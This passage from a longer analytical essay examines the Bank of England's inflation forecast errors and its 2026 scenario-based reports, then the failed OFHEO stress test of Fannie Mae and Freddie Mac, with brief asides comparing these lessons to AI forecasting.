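The Bank's inflation forecasts for two or three years ahead, which drew on all its specialised models and meetings, were no more accurate than a formula using only past inflation. COMPASS on its own was slightly more accurate. However, that comparison favours COMPASS because staff tested the 2025 version, which they had designed after seeing the surge, although they gave it only the data available at each date. Coroneo, who works outside the Bank, found that the Bank's inflation forecasts significantly outperformed common statistical benchmarks, so the result may depend on the period and the choice of benchmarks.

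Staff conclude that most of the decline in accuracy came from a more volatile economy, since every forecasting method got worse at the same time. This seems right, but it shows only that no better forecast was available. It doesn't rule out that someone could have built one, because the other methods were all based on data from much the same calm decades, and the staff themselves allow that the forecasts could be improved.

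### Rerunning the forecast with the right gas price

Rerunning an old forecast with the true conditioning paths divides its error into two parts:

y − f(assumed) = [f(true) − f(assumed)] + [y − f(true)]

y is the outcome, f(assumed) is the forecast as published, and f(true) is the forecast rerun with the true paths. The first bracket is the error due to the assumptions. The second is the error from everything else, including faulty models, poor judgement, and shocks that none of the paths covers. The street fair expected 4,000 people and got 900, an error of −3,100. If the rerun with rain gives 2,500, −1,500 of the error comes from the weather assumption and −1,600 from misjudging the crowd.

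For the last quarter of 2022, y was 10.8% and the published forecast was about 2.6%. The true energy prices add about 4 points to the forecast and bring it to roughly 6.6%:

8.2 = (6.6 − 2.6) + (10.8 − 6.6) = 4.0 + 4.2

Energy accounts for about half of the peak error. The Bank of England attributes most of the other half to global factors, mainly the export prices of Britain's trading partners, which rose sharply as economies reopened after the pandemic and supply chains were disrupted.

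| Part of the peak error | Points | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Energy prices | About 4 | A market-based assumption |
| World export prices, with their usual effect | Almost 1 | The staff's own forecast of the world economy |
| World export prices, extra effect | About 2 | The link between world prices and British ones |
| Remainder | A little over 1 | Other causes, including changes in how companies set prices |

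The middle two rows both concern "global factors", but they are different kinds of failure. The staff could have avoided the first by forecasting world export prices correctly. The second would have remained even if they had, because the Bank's standard assumptions understated how quickly and fully foreign prices reach British shops. A forecaster in August 2021 who knew every future energy and export price, but relied on those assumptions, would have predicted inflation of around 7.6% and still missed by about 3 percentage points. Even so, a committee that expected 7.6% would surely have raised interest rates sooner.

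The 4 points for energy also need care, because staff calculated them with the revised version of COMPASS, which treats energy in more detail than the 2021 models did. They are probably a good estimate of energy's effect on inflation, but the Bank might not have forecast the same effect in 2021 even with the right gas price. Any difference would be a fault in the old models. Rerunning the old forecast with the old model and corrected assumptions shows whether an assumption or the model failed. Staff did this in a second calculation, which combines energy with interest rates, the exchange rate and government policy.

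### What the assumptions could not explain

After the peak, better assumptions would have helped much less. In forecasts published since August 2021, inflation two years ahead was on average nearly 2 percentage points higher than forecast, and wage growth nearly 3 points higher. Most of the inflation error remained when staff reran the models of the time with what actually happened in place of the conditioning assumptions. Gas prices fell further than the forecasts of late 2021 and the first eight months of 2022 had assumed, which should have made inflation lower than forecast two years later.

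For economic growth, by contrast, the conditioning paths explain most of the two-year errors in the same exercise. The method can therefore roughly separate errors caused by the conditioning paths from errors caused by the Bank's understanding of the economy, and it points toward the latter for inflation after 2022.

The leading explanation is that the first wave of inflation set off a second. People who had seen prices jump expected them to keep rising and asked for higher pay, and companies passed the cost on. Staff used a British version of a model that Bernanke built with the economist Olivier Blanchard to estimate that this effect added nearly 1 percentage point to inflation in late 2023. Workers may also have become less willing to accept pay rises below inflation, or companies quicker to raise prices, in ways that will last. The evidence is thin because staff had only 13 one-year-ahead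 forecast errors and five three-year-ahead ones to work with.

An earlier study by Bank staff, Bank Underground's *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at the Bank of England* (2024), had suggested the same. It used forecasts from late 2011 to early 2024 to test the relationships inside the Bank's models. If inflation tends to exceed the forecast whenever staff correctly predict strong wage growth, for example, the models probably understate the effect of wages on prices. The results suggested that the Bank had understated this effect in forecasts two to three years ahead. It also seemed to have underestimated how much low unemployment adds to inflation, and how strongly and quickly higher interest rates reduce it. Underestimating the effect of interest rates would have made inflation forecasts too high, which partly offset the other two errors. These tests look at two variables at a time and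 their results can change with the choice of years, and the staff treat them as leads to follow up.

Bernanke's test for groupthink gives a fairly reassuring result for the 2022 inflation peak, because so much of the forecast error came from prices that hardly anyone had predicted, but a less reassuring one for the two years that followed.

### Was the miss unavoidable or was the Bank slow?

Taylor thinks the failure is easy to exaggerate. He argues that the Bank's models would have predicted much of what happened to inflation if the Bank had known future energy prices and other global factors. Neither the Bank nor the markets could have known these, so he calls faulting the Bank for missing them "a strange definition of failure".

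Taylor's argument is a fair defence of the people who made the August 2021 forecast. It is a weaker objection to the evaluation, because staff use hindsight to diagnose the error and say explicitly that their findings do not imply that the committee set interest rates wrongly. The argument also covers only the part of the error that true inputs would have removed, and the persistent misses after 2022 mostly remain even with those inputs.

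In *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) accept that unpredictable shocks explain some of the failure but argue that the Bank was also slow to react. Its shortest-range forecasts kept missing in the same direction, by growing amounts. If a forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low, and its errors are independent, six errors in a row will have the same sign only about 3% of the time. Short-range errors are better for detecting this kind of failure because longer-range errors overlap. A single jump in gas prices can throw off four consecutive quarterly forecasts of inflation a year ahead, so those four errors count as one surprise.

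*A Novel Approach to Forecasting after Large Forecast Errors* describes a remedy. After a large miss, the forecaster first adds a correction that puts the next forecast back on track. The forecaster then tests whether the miss looks like a lasting jump in the level of prices or the start of a new trend, and replaces the correction with an adjustment for whichever fits. When applied to British inflation, the method made seven large errors in all, but no long run of them.

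The method's obvious weakness is that its inventors tested it on the episode that inspired it. A rule that detects new trends quickly may also misclassify a brief spike as a trend, and improving the forecast for the next quarter does not necessarily improve the one for two years out, where the Bank's trouble lasted longest. In INET Oxford's *Bank of England mis-forecasts spur development of new methods*, Castle proposes adding the method to the Bank's models, not replacing them. Hendry says in the same piece that some of Bernanke's recommendations "were not well thought out" and that equally important ones were missing.

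Taylor and his critics are talking about different forecasts. Nobody could have expected the Bank in August 2021 to foresee the gas price, but by the following summer it had a run of errors to learn from. Committee members responded by raising their inflation forecasts to allow for the second wave, and staff calculate that this reduced the errors on average. But the Oxford economists seem to be right on this point, because the committee took until August 2023, two years after the forecast that missed the peak, to set out its view that the wave would fade more slowly than it had built up.

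The AI forecasts that Todd scored also missed in one direction, as nearly all of them predicted slower progress than occurred. They all covered the same 18 months, so they should count as far fewer separate surprises than there were forecasts. The misses are still a reason to check whether the forecasters' methods share a fault before using those methods again.

### Did publishing the errors change the models?

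The Bank has changed a good deal since 2022, although not always because of a published evaluation.

| Weakness | Who had pointed it out | What the Bank has done |
|---|---|---|
| Crude treatment of energy | Bernanke's 2024 review | Revised COMPASS, in use since February 2025 |
| Effect of world export prices | Staff analysis of the 2021–23 errors | Built a new model to forecast them |
| Speed at which interest rates work | Staff study of 2024 | Made the response faster in the models it uses to compare policies |
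| Too few alternative scenarios | Reviews of 2012 and 2024 | Published two in 2015, a few in 2021–22, and now uses them regularly |
| Wage and unemployment forecasts | Evaluations of 2015, 2024 and 2026 | Plans more work on the models |
| Interest rates taken from markets | Bernanke's 2024 review | Still conditioned its February 2026 central forecast on them |

The first three rows are encouraging because, in each case, staff traced an error to a particular relationship and changed the model. But all of those changes came before the evaluation report, or at least before its publication, so the report can be credited only with explaining them. Such a large and embarrassing error would have pushed the Bank to improve its treatment of energy even without the report.

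The lower rows are a better test, because the Bank had published warnings long before the surge. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2015 the Bank's Independent Evaluation Office found the wage and unemployment forecasts to be biased and inefficient. Eleven years later, staff found the same problems in both. The Bank had predicted too much wage growth from 2015 to 2019 and far too little from 2022, so the forecasters had not simply repeated the same error. They still had no reliable account of how wages behave, and better modelling of the labour market is still listed as future work.

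David Stockton, who reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2012, warned about incremental forecasts and recommended publishing alternative scenarios. The Bank did this in two reports in 2015, then largely stopped until the energy crisis. When Bernanke made much the same recommendations 12 years after Stockton, some staff told him that scenarios took too much time away from the central forecast. Publishing a recommendation evidently achieves little if staff don't have time to carry it out.

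The Bank has also found it hard to stop building each forecast on the last, and Taylor's account of the year to February 2026 shows the errors this can cause. Inflation and wage growth now tended to come in below the central forecast and unemployment above it. He blames the assumption that Bank Rate would follow the market path, which was higher than most traders expected because it included a risk premium. Rates that high should have pulled inflation below 2% in the second and third years of the forecast. For inflation to end near the target instead, the forecast had to contain extra spending, including a recovery in consumption and investment that never came. Each forecast carried over the distortion from the one before. Taylor is one member of a divided committee and has long argued against using the market path, so others may weigh the causes differently. Still, the Bank had kept the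 assumption after reading Bernanke's warning about it.

Bank staff scored the Bank's own forecasts, so it matters that outsiders can check part of their work. Abiry and colleagues released the code for the accuracy, bias and efficiency tests, along with a dataset of about two million records. But the published toolkit leaves out the more specialised economic methods, including the reruns with true conditioning paths, so the claim that energy explains half of the peak error is harder for outsiders to test than the claim that the Bank did as well as its rivals.

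It will also take years to learn whether the repairs worked. The latest three-year forecast that staff could score in the report was from August 2022. The Bank first used the revised COMPASS for its February 2025 forecast, so nobody can score all three years of that forecast until 2028.

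## The Bank of England's April 2026 report: three scenarios and no central forecast

The Bank's February 2026 forecast was out of date within weeks. Staff had expected inflation to fall to 2.0% by the third quarter. Then the Iran war began and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for Middle Eastern oil and gas. Oil rose from $64 a barrel before the February forecast to an average of $100 in the three weeks to 22 April.

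The Bank of England's April 2026 *Monetary Policy Report* contained three scenarios, A, B and C, and no central forecast. Nobody knew how long the war would disrupt energy supplies, or how strongly British wages and prices would react, and the Bank judged that a range of outcomes would serve policymakers better than a single path. According to Taylor, the Bank had left out its central forecast only once before in recent memory, in May 2020. Even then it published a single scenario that reflected the committee's best guess about the pandemic, whereas none of the three April 2026 scenarios was a best guess.

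### How A, B and C differ

Expensive energy raises British inflation directly, through petrol and household bills, and indirectly, as companies pass on their own energy costs. It can also lead to further rises in pay and prices, called second-round effects, which typically come one to three years later. Such effects probably kept inflation high after the 2022 peak. Interest rates work too slowly to stop the direct effects, so the Bank's main task is to prevent the second-round ones.

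| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy prices | Follow futures prices | Follow futures prices for six months, then stay higher | Rise sharply and stay high |
| Oil, peak and end (per barrel) | $108, $72 | $108, $81 | $130, $92 |
| Gas, peak and end (pence per therm) | 114, about 60 | 114, 86 | 211, 104 |
| Second-round effects | None, because households save more and demand is weak | Modest | Strong and persistent |
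| Inflation peak | 3.6%, end of 2026 | 3.7%, end of 2026 | 6.2%, early 2027 |
| Inflation in mid-2029 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Interest rates, compared with February | Higher, but by less than markets expected | Higher, roughly as markets expected | Much higher, about 5.25% by early 2027 |

(Press reports, including Khaleej Times' *Bank of England holds rates, warns of inflation threat from Iran war* (2026), put C's oil peak at $127.)

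Staff set Scenario C's energy prices at roughly the 95th percentile implied by options, contracts whose value depends on how far a price moves. Option prices indicate that traders saw about a 1 in 20 chance of energy costing even more. That chance covers energy alone, and Scenario C also includes strong second-round effects. If such effects had a 60% chance once energy was that expensive (an invented figure), the chance of both would be 3%.

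The inflation figures for all three scenarios are based on the same interest rate path, implied by market prices, which peaks at 4.2% in 2027. That path blends traders' views of many possible futures, so it is probably too high for A and too low for C. This helps explain why inflation ends below the 2% target in A and above it in C. Inflation would reach the 6.2% peak if the Bank kept to the market path during a severe shock, which it had no intention of doing. When staff modelled Bank Rate rising to about 5.25%, inflation peaked lower and fell faster, but the economy was weaker and the risk of recession greater.

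### Announcing the response in advance

Scenarios let a central bank describe its response before it knows what will happen. In the minutes accompanying the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, April 2026* (2026), the committee said that scenario C would probably require a forceful rise in interest rates, while scenarios A and B would require less restrictive policy.

Members also used the scenarios to explain their disagreements, most of which a single collective forecast would have hidden. Three of the nine, including the Governor, Andrew Bailey, put most weight on B. Dave Ramsden weighted A and B equally, and Megan Greene thought inflation might end up between B and C. Taylor expected something close to A. Swati Dhingra ruled nothing out. Huw Pill, the only member to vote for an immediate rise, thought second-round effects could be stronger than in any of the scenarios. Catherine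 Mann objected to the model behind all three scenarios.

Former members of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee told Central Banking that the scenario approach is still the best way to forecast the likely path of interest rates (*BoE’s scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members*).

Outsiders used the scenarios. Taylor reports that when the Bank surveyed people in financial markets, they gave different interest rates for A, B and C, broadly in line with the rates he would expect. ING's *Bank of England poised for July rate hike on energy spike* (2026) placed its energy forecast about halfway between B and C and predicted that inflation would peak at 4.3%. Readers who knew the Bank's scenarios could see at once how ING's view differed and what it might mean for interest rates.

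It is harder to show that the scenarios changed what people expected the Bank to do. After the April decision, ING expected a rise in June while the US bank Citi expected no change all year, although they may have disagreed more about the war than about how the Bank would respond to it. Traders had raised their interest-rate expectations as soon as the war began, two months before the scenarios appeared. Pittaway (2026), in *Ignore the rate rise, worry about the forecast*, estimates that mortgage rates rose by about a percentage point while Bank Rate did not change. Traders evidently had a fair idea of how the Bank responds to expensive energy before it published scenarios A, B and C.

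### The unpublished baseline

Taylor argues that the central forecast still existed in April. Write a forecast as

F = f(D, M)

where D stands for the conditioning paths, such as energy prices, and M for the relationships inside the model. To build a scenario, staff change D, M or both and recalculate F. They need an original D and M to change, and together these produce a baseline whether or not the Bank publishes it.

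He then reconstructs the baseline for April, using futures prices for energy and the Bank's usual assumptions about second-round effects. He calls it T, for traditional, and it falls between A and B. The committee seems to have known about it at the time, because Taylor's statement in the April minutes mentions a "path with standard treatment".

Taylor is right that staff need a starting point, but it doesn't have to be the most likely outcome. They could have started from scenario A and described B and C as departures from it, and the arithmetic would have been the same. Taylor is more persuasive when he says that households and companies need some idea of what is most likely, and that if the Bank doesn't supply one, other people will.

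He is also right that an error in the baseline affects every scenario built on it. Suppose staff start from inflation of 3.0% when the correct figure is 2.5%, then add 0.2, 0.7 and 3 points for three energy shocks. They publish 3.2%, 3.7% and 6.0%, all half a point too high. The gaps between the scenarios are correct, so readers can't detect the shared error from the range.

Something like this happened within two months. Inflation was 2.6% in June, 0.4 percentage points below what staff had expected under scenarios A and B, and further below their projection for C. According to the July edition of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), price rises had slowed across a wide range of goods and services, especially food. None of the scenarios included this slowdown, because they differed mainly in energy prices and second-round effects.

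All three scenarios were also gloomy about the labour market, with unemployment reaching at least 5.5% in 2027. By November, the Bank expected it to be 4.8% at the end of 2026 and 5.0% a year later. Mann had warned in April that the model exaggerated how much the economy would weaken. She looks right about that so far, though there is still little sign of the stronger second-round effects she also expected.

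*AI 2027* could have the same problem. Its two endings branch from a single story, so if that story gives OpenBrain too large a lead over its rivals, both endings contain that error.

### Readers choose the middle one

Charles Goodhart, a former committee member, has pointed out that an odd number of scenarios can be unfortunate because people tend to assume the middle one is central. Some commentators treated scenario B this way. *BoE*, a market note from the broker TMGM, quotes analysts at the bank DBS who attribute B's figures to the Bank's "baseline scenario". Traders Union's *Bank of England oil shock forecasts face credibility questions*, which summarises criticism in the Financial Times, states that most committee members supported B, but the minutes show that only three of the nine put most weight on it.

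Readers who took Scenario B for a forecast made an understandable mistake, since the Governor was one of the three. But they missed that the Bank had deliberately built B on energy prices that stayed above the futures path, to explore the risk that futures prices were too low.

Taylor suggests varying the number of scenarios and giving the public some guidance on how likely each one is. An even number would remove the middle scenario, though readers could still average the two nearest the centre. Rough odds would address the problem more directly, and a committee whose members disagree could publish a range of odds.

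Researchers have run some experiments on how people respond when a central bank communicates uncertainty. Taylor cites *Anchors aweigh?* (2026), by McMahon, Naylor, Rholes and Rickards, to support his view that single-number forecasts are fragile and that fan charts are a useful reminder of this. He doesn't describe their results, so the citation does little to show whether people understand a fan chart better than a set of scenarios. The reaction to B is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it suggests that professional readers will supply a central forecast themselves when they aren't given one.

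### The combinations left out

The April scenarios changed two things at once. Taylor separates them in a grid with three energy paths and three strengths of second-round effects.

| Energy prices | No second-round effects | Usual second-round effects | Strong second-round effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow futures prices | A | T | Not published |
| Stay higher for longer | Not published | B | M |
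| Rise sharply and stay high | Not published | Not published | C |

From A to B to C, energy becomes more expensive and wages and prices also respond more strongly. In mid-2028, for example, inflation is 1.5% in A and 2.0% in B. About 0.2 percentage points of the gap come directly from energy prices, roughly another 0.2 come from second-round effects, and the small remainder reflects other differences, including weaker demand in A. The Bank charted the second-round effects in B and C separately, so readers could work out some of this. But the three scenarios don't show what would happen if energy prices rose only moderately and wages responded strongly, or if energy became very expensive and wages responded little.

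M, which Taylor takes from a speech by Greene, is the first of those cases. It combines B's energy prices with second-round effects proportionally as strong as C's. Taylor plots all nine combinations, using rough calculations by staff. Energy prices explain most of the differences between them in the first year, and the strength of second-round effects makes little difference until the second and third years.

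B and M would look almost identical for a year, but M needs higher interest rates, which take time to work. If the committee waited for data that distinguished the two, it would act late. Bailey said in April that waiting for hard evidence of inflation pressures would leave things too late.

Taylor also gives the best defence of the diagonal, which is that a large energy shock may itself cause wages and prices to respond more strongly. In that case, "the diagonal may not be a choice but an inevitability". Nine lines on a chart are also hard to read, but the Bank could have published M alone and shown the most important missing risk with one extra line.

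Forethought's comparison of AI arrival dates has a similar gap. Its 2035 case has both more time and better-prepared governments than its 2027 case, so if the later date looks better, a reader can't tell how much each difference contributes.

### Do April's figures fit the Bank's earlier ones?

In August 2025 the Bank published oil-price multipliers, which estimate how much a given rise in the oil price changes inflation and output. According to Traders Union, the Financial Times applied these multipliers to the energy prices in the April report. The newspaper got much higher inflation in scenario B than the Bank had published, and much lower output in both B and C. One of the Bank's two sets of multipliers implied a moderate recession by mid-2027.

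The newspaper also questioned why economic growth was so similar in all three scenarios. In the Bank's table, growth in the year to mid-2027 is 0.8% in A and B and 0.5% in C. Gas prices make this similarity more surprising, because they peak 85% higher in C than in B, compared with about 20% higher for oil.

Two of the Bank's assumptions explain part of the similarity. Scenario A has the cheapest energy, but its households save unusually heavily, which holds down growth. Scenario C has much higher inflation than A and B but the same path for interest rates, so real borrowing costs are lower, which probably supports spending. If the Bank raised rates as staff suggested, growth in C would be weaker.

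These assumptions don't explain why the August multipliers imply such different results. The multipliers themselves may be wrong, as Traders Union describes them as three to four times larger than those of other major central banks. Events since April also suggest smaller effects. The Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) found that companies had passed on less of their energy costs than expected and that the economy had been more resilient. It forecast growth of 2.2% in the year to the end of 2026 and 1.0% in the following year.

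The April figures were probably more accurate, but the criticism was still useful. The April report did not mention the August multipliers, so anyone who had relied on them had no way to know whether the Bank still believed them.

### The central forecast returns

By July the outlook had improved. The United States and Iran had agreed a ceasefire in June. It was already breaking down, but oil averaged $78 a barrel in the three weeks before the forecast. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary and Minutes July 2026* (2026) records a view among members that the range of likely energy prices had probably narrowed since April.

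The July report brought back the central forecast, along with a "milder" and an "adverse" scenario. Staff chose the scenarios partly with a new statistical method that compares the spread of a set of scenarios with a benchmark range of outcomes. *Making scenarios add up* (Brignone, Goel and colleagues, 2026) presents the method as a check on whether scenarios capture the main risks. Inflation peaked at 3.2% in the central forecast and 4.5% in the adverse scenario. The Bank said that an outcome as bad as scenario C was still possible but less likely.

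The fighting then intensified, and oil averaged $108 in October. In November the Bank's new central forecast was that inflation would reach about 5% in mid-2027, higher than the peak in July's adverse scenario, even with the statistical check. The forecast was still inside the April range, because C went up to 6.2%. Dropping C looked reasonable when oil cost $78, but the Bank would have lost little by keeping it.

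The table compares the April scenarios with the latest figures. In the last column, only the June 2026 inflation rate is an actual outcome, and the other figures come from the November forecast.

| | A | B | C | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, second quarter of 2026 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.6% | 2.6% in June |
| Inflation, mid-2027 | 2.9% | 3.2% | 5.6% | About 5% |
| Direct contribution of energy, mid-2027 (points) | −0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | About 1.4 in early 2027 |
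| Private-sector wage growth, mid-2027 | 3.0% | 3.4% | 4.6% | 3.5% at the end of 2027 |
| Unemployment, mid-2027 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.6% | 5.0% at the end of 2027 |

Energy is adding about as much to inflation as in Scenario C, while the Bank expects wage growth close to Scenario B's. The closest match in Taylor's grid is therefore very expensive energy with the usual second-round effects, a combination the Bank did not publish in April. The closest match could change, because second-round effects take a year or more to appear and the Bank now expects them to add a little over half a percentage point to inflation in the later part of its forecast.

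Because no scenario combined expensive energy with a weak wage response, the Bank also gave no advance guidance for that case. In April the committee had described what it would do if energy was expensive and wages responded strongly. In November energy was expensive but there was little evidence of any wage response, and the committee raised Bank Rate by a quarter of a point to 4%. That decision fits the reasoning in the April minutes, but nobody could have predicted it from the three scenarios.

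The November report keeps the central forecast and adds two scenarios. The weaker-demand scenario uses the same energy prices as the central forecast, so readers can see the effect of weaker demand and no second-round effects without having to adjust for cheaper energy. The adverse scenario still combines higher energy prices with stronger second-round effects.

### Borrowing from Sweden and the euro area

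Taylor would also stop using market prices for the interest-rate path. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, publishes a path that its staff produce with a model, and shows a range of outcomes around it. The US Federal Reserve publishes the path that each of its policymakers prefers. If the Bank of England modelled its own decisions, it could give each scenario a suitable interest-rate path, and its headline figures for scenario C would include the forceful response it had promised.

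The usual objections are that nine members would struggle to agree on a path and that the public might take it as a commitment. Taylor replies that policymakers in Sweden and the United States disagree too, and that people already read commitments into forecasts based on market prices. He has a good case because market prices have a poor record, although this time they did better than the Bank's survey. In April they implied some increase in Bank Rate during 2026, while the typical survey respondent expected no change, and the Bank raised it in November.

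He also recommends copying the European Central Bank, which keeps a library of scenarios under continuous review. When a new risk appears, policymakers can use a scenario that staff have already worked through instead of designing one in the middle of a crisis. This would help with the shortage of staff time that Bernanke found at the Bank of England.

A library of scenarios can include only the risks that somebody has thought of, and the European Central Bank missed the inflation surge of 2021–23 by slightly more than the Bank of England did. The library's scenarios also go out of date. July's adverse scenario was too mild by November, and it would have falsely reassured anyone who used it without checking the price of oil.

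## The fixed stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The Bank of England could replace an outdated scenario within months. The American regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had less freedom because its own regulation specified both the scenario and the model that turned it into a capital requirement. From 2002 to 2008 the regulator ran the same house-price path through the same default equations. Both companies passed the test every quarter, and in September 2008 the government had to rescue them.

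The two companies buy home loans from lenders. They keep some and bundle the rest into securities, which they sell with a promise to cover the losses if borrowers default. By mid-2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages. In 1992 Congress created a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to set their capital with a stress test. OFHEO (1998) promised Congress that the test would match capital to risk more closely than other federal capital rules did.

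### From a scenario to a capital requirement

The 1992 law, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Risk-based capital levels*, required each company to hold enough capital to survive ten years of heavy mortgage losses and a large change in interest rates. It fixed the interest-rate paths by formula. If the ten-year Treasury yield had been 5% for the past three years, it would fall to 2.5% over the first year in one scenario and rise to 8.75% in the other, then stay at that level for the remaining nine years. The requirement was based on whichever scenario needed more capital.

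For mortgage losses, the law required OFHEO to find the worst period of at least two years in any group of neighbouring states with at least 5% of the US population. The final rule, OFHEO's *Risk-Based Capital* (2001), used loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. Over ten years, 14.9% of these loans defaulted, with an average loss of 63.3% of the balance, so the total loss was 9.4% of the amount lent.

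House prices in the scenario followed their actual course from 1984 to 1993 in a slightly different region, which included Texas but not Mississippi. Prices therefore rose by 2% over the first ten quarters before they began to fall, as the Federal Reserve economists Frame, Gerardi and Willen point out in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015). Prices then fell 11% from peak to trough.

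The model then worked out what borrowers would do. In any period a borrower can default, repay early or keep paying, and the equations gave a probability for each:

P(default) = eᵃ / (1 + eᵃ + eᵇ)

P(early repayment) = eᵇ / (1 + eᵃ + eᵇ)

Here *a* and *b* are scores that add up weights for a loan's features, such as its age and its original size relative to the value of the house. House prices affected the scores through the chance that the borrower now owed more than the house was worth. Raising that chance from the lowest band (under 5%) to the highest (over 35%) added 2.4 to *a*, which multiplied the odds of default, relative to keeping up the payments, by e²·⁴, or about 11. OFHEO had estimated the weights from loans made between 1979 and 1997.

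OFHEO used these probabilities to project each company's losses and income, and found the month in which its capital would be lowest. In the rule's own example, a company starts with $10 billion in capital and has $1 billion left in its worst month, in today's money, so $9 billion would have been just enough. The law adds 30% for management and operations risk, which raises the requirement to $11.7 billion, so the company fails the test even though it would survive the scenario.

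### Six years of passes

When both companies passed the test the first time it was applied, OFHEO's director, Armando Falcon, called it "a success". Fannie Mae commissioned a 2002 paper from the economists Stiglitz, Orszag and Orszag, who put the odds of the stress scenario at one in 500,000 or less. They concluded that a company with enough capital to pass had an "effectively zero" risk of default. That conclusion depends both on the scenario being very unlikely and on the model correctly estimating the company's losses in that scenario or anything milder.

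On 10 July 2008, Falcon's successor, James Lockhart, still described both companies as adequately capitalized in a statement (OFHEO, 2008). The last test results, which OFHEO's successor, FHFA, published after the rescue, were consistent with his description.

| | Fannie Mae | Freddie Mac |
|---|---|---|
| Capital required, 31 March 2008 | $23.1 billion | $26.1 billion |
| Capital required, 30 June 2008 | $36.3 billion | $20.1 billion |
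| Capital held, 30 June 2008 | $55.6 billion | $42.9 billion |

Freddie Mac's requirement fell by almost a quarter over three months while the housing market worsened. Ten weeks after the June test, the government took control of both companies, and the Treasury eventually put $187.5 billion into them.

FHFA attributed the rescue partly to events after the test date. Markets deteriorated in July and August, and the companies could no longer raise capital or borrow on normal terms. The later losses were too large for this to be a good defence of the test, even though a panic can bring down a company that has enough capital. The companies began 2008 with $71 billion of capital between them, and by the end of 2010 their guarantees on home loans alone had lost $181 billion.

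### Separating the model from the scenario

Frame and colleagues rebuilt the test for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. To isolate the model's own error, they first ran OFHEO's equations with actual house prices and interest rates. Bank of England staff later did something similar with energy prices. For the end of 2007, the equations predicted a two-year default rate of about 0.5%, but the actual rate was 2.0%. In 2008 the actual rate reached 2.5%, while the prediction barely changed.

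They then re-estimated the weights every quarter from the previous seven years of loans, which alone removed about half of the error after 2006. The weights on heavy borrowing had changed a lot. In data from before 2000, people who had borrowed more than 90% of their home's value were about four times as likely to default as people who had borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely.

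A third version added data on credit scores, missing paperwork on borrowers' incomes, and county unemployment and house prices. It predicted the surge in defaults but then predicted too many. Most of the improvement came from the county data. Credit scores and missing paperwork, which people often blame for the mortgage crisis, hardly improved the forecasts.

To measure the other error, the economists replaced OFHEO's house-price path with the actual path after 2006, when national prices fell by almost 18%. The table shows when each version of the test would first have required capital above the existing legal minimum of 0.45% of the guaranteed loans.

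| Model | With OFHEO's house prices | With actual house prices |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original weights | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Weights re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Around the start of 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with extra variables | Near the end of 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 |

Correcting either the weights or the house prices would have brought the warning forward by nine months. The mild house prices lowered the predicted ten-year default rate by about 2 percentage points throughout, while the old weights lowered it by 1 to 3 points until 2006 and by about 6 points by the end of 2008.

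With OFHEO's mild house prices still assumed, the original model's capital requirement at the time of the rescue was 0.51% of these mortgages, or $20 billion on roughly $3.9 trillion of loans. Re-estimating the weights raised the requirement to 1.7%, and adding the extra variables raised it to 3.7%, or $144 billion. The two companies held $98 billion at the end of June, so with the extra variables in the model, even OFHEO's own scenario would have wiped out their capital.

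These figures are approximate. OFHEO had adjusted its weights so that the model would reproduce the losses in the four benchmark states. Frame and colleagues lacked the data to repeat that adjustment, so they left it out of all three versions. They doubt that the omission makes much difference.

OFHEO deserves more blame for the test's weights than for its house-price scenario. It could have re-estimated the weights with data available at the time, but national house prices had never fallen that far since records began, and the credit-rating agencies missed the danger too. The economists also point out that a test isn't necessarily bad because its scenario turns out too mild. Requiring enough capital to survive any disaster might cost the economy more than it saves.

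The economists do criticise the ten quarters of rising prices, because loans are most likely to default in their first few years. This criticism is less certain than their other findings. OFHEO's rule puts the peak in defaults between the fourth and seventh years, by which time prices in the scenario were falling. The economists also replaced the whole path at once, so their results can't show how much harm the initial rise in prices did.

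### Loans the companies had not yet bought

The test had a third problem, which better weights and harsher house prices would not have fixed. The law required OFHEO to assume that the companies would buy no new mortgages during the ten years, beyond those they had already agreed to buy. OFHEO was therefore testing whether they could survive with the loans they had on the day of the test. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Even the best version of the test implied that, two years earlier, the companies could have survived the same housing crash with no capital, which Frame and colleagues find implausible.

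A 2002 report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, explained that OFHEO would be able to add new business to the stress test from September 2005, but advised against it because any assumption about future loans would be speculative. Assuming that the companies would stop buying loans was also speculative, and much less realistic. An AI company that tests only its current models has a similar gap in its testing.

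Adding new business would also have helped with timing. In the rebuilt test, the requirement rises from almost nothing to 3.7% in less than two years. A regulator enforcing it would have ordered the companies to raise huge sums or cut back on mortgages just as the housing market was failing.

### Why OFHEO left the weights alone

The law required OFHEO to consult the public on the test, to publish the model, and to describe it in enough detail for an outsider to run it. OFHEO responded by printing every equation and weight in the rule. Its acting director, Mark Kinsey, told Congress in 1999 that "the model can't be a black box". The companies needed to anticipate their requirements, and investors needed to be able to check them. OFHEO also wanted to hold both companies to the same standard, which would have been difficult if each had run a model of its own. (The Federal Reserve has faced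 a similar argument over how much to disclose about its stress tests of banks.)

Some commenters on the draft rule wanted a routine for updating it. Fannie Mae wanted OFHEO to limit changes severely, so that the requirement would be stable enough to plan around. OFHEO committed to neither. It predicted that its continuing research would "doubtlessly, suggest reestimation of the models", but it never re-estimated them.

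The legal process made changes slow, but it didn't prevent them. OFHEO's *Risk-Based Capital Regulation Loss Severity Amendments Correction* lists five amendments to the rule between 2002 and 2006. A sixth shows how long a useful correction took. Leaving out interest, insurance and delays, OFHEO's formula for the loss on a defaulted loan, as a share of the balance, was roughly

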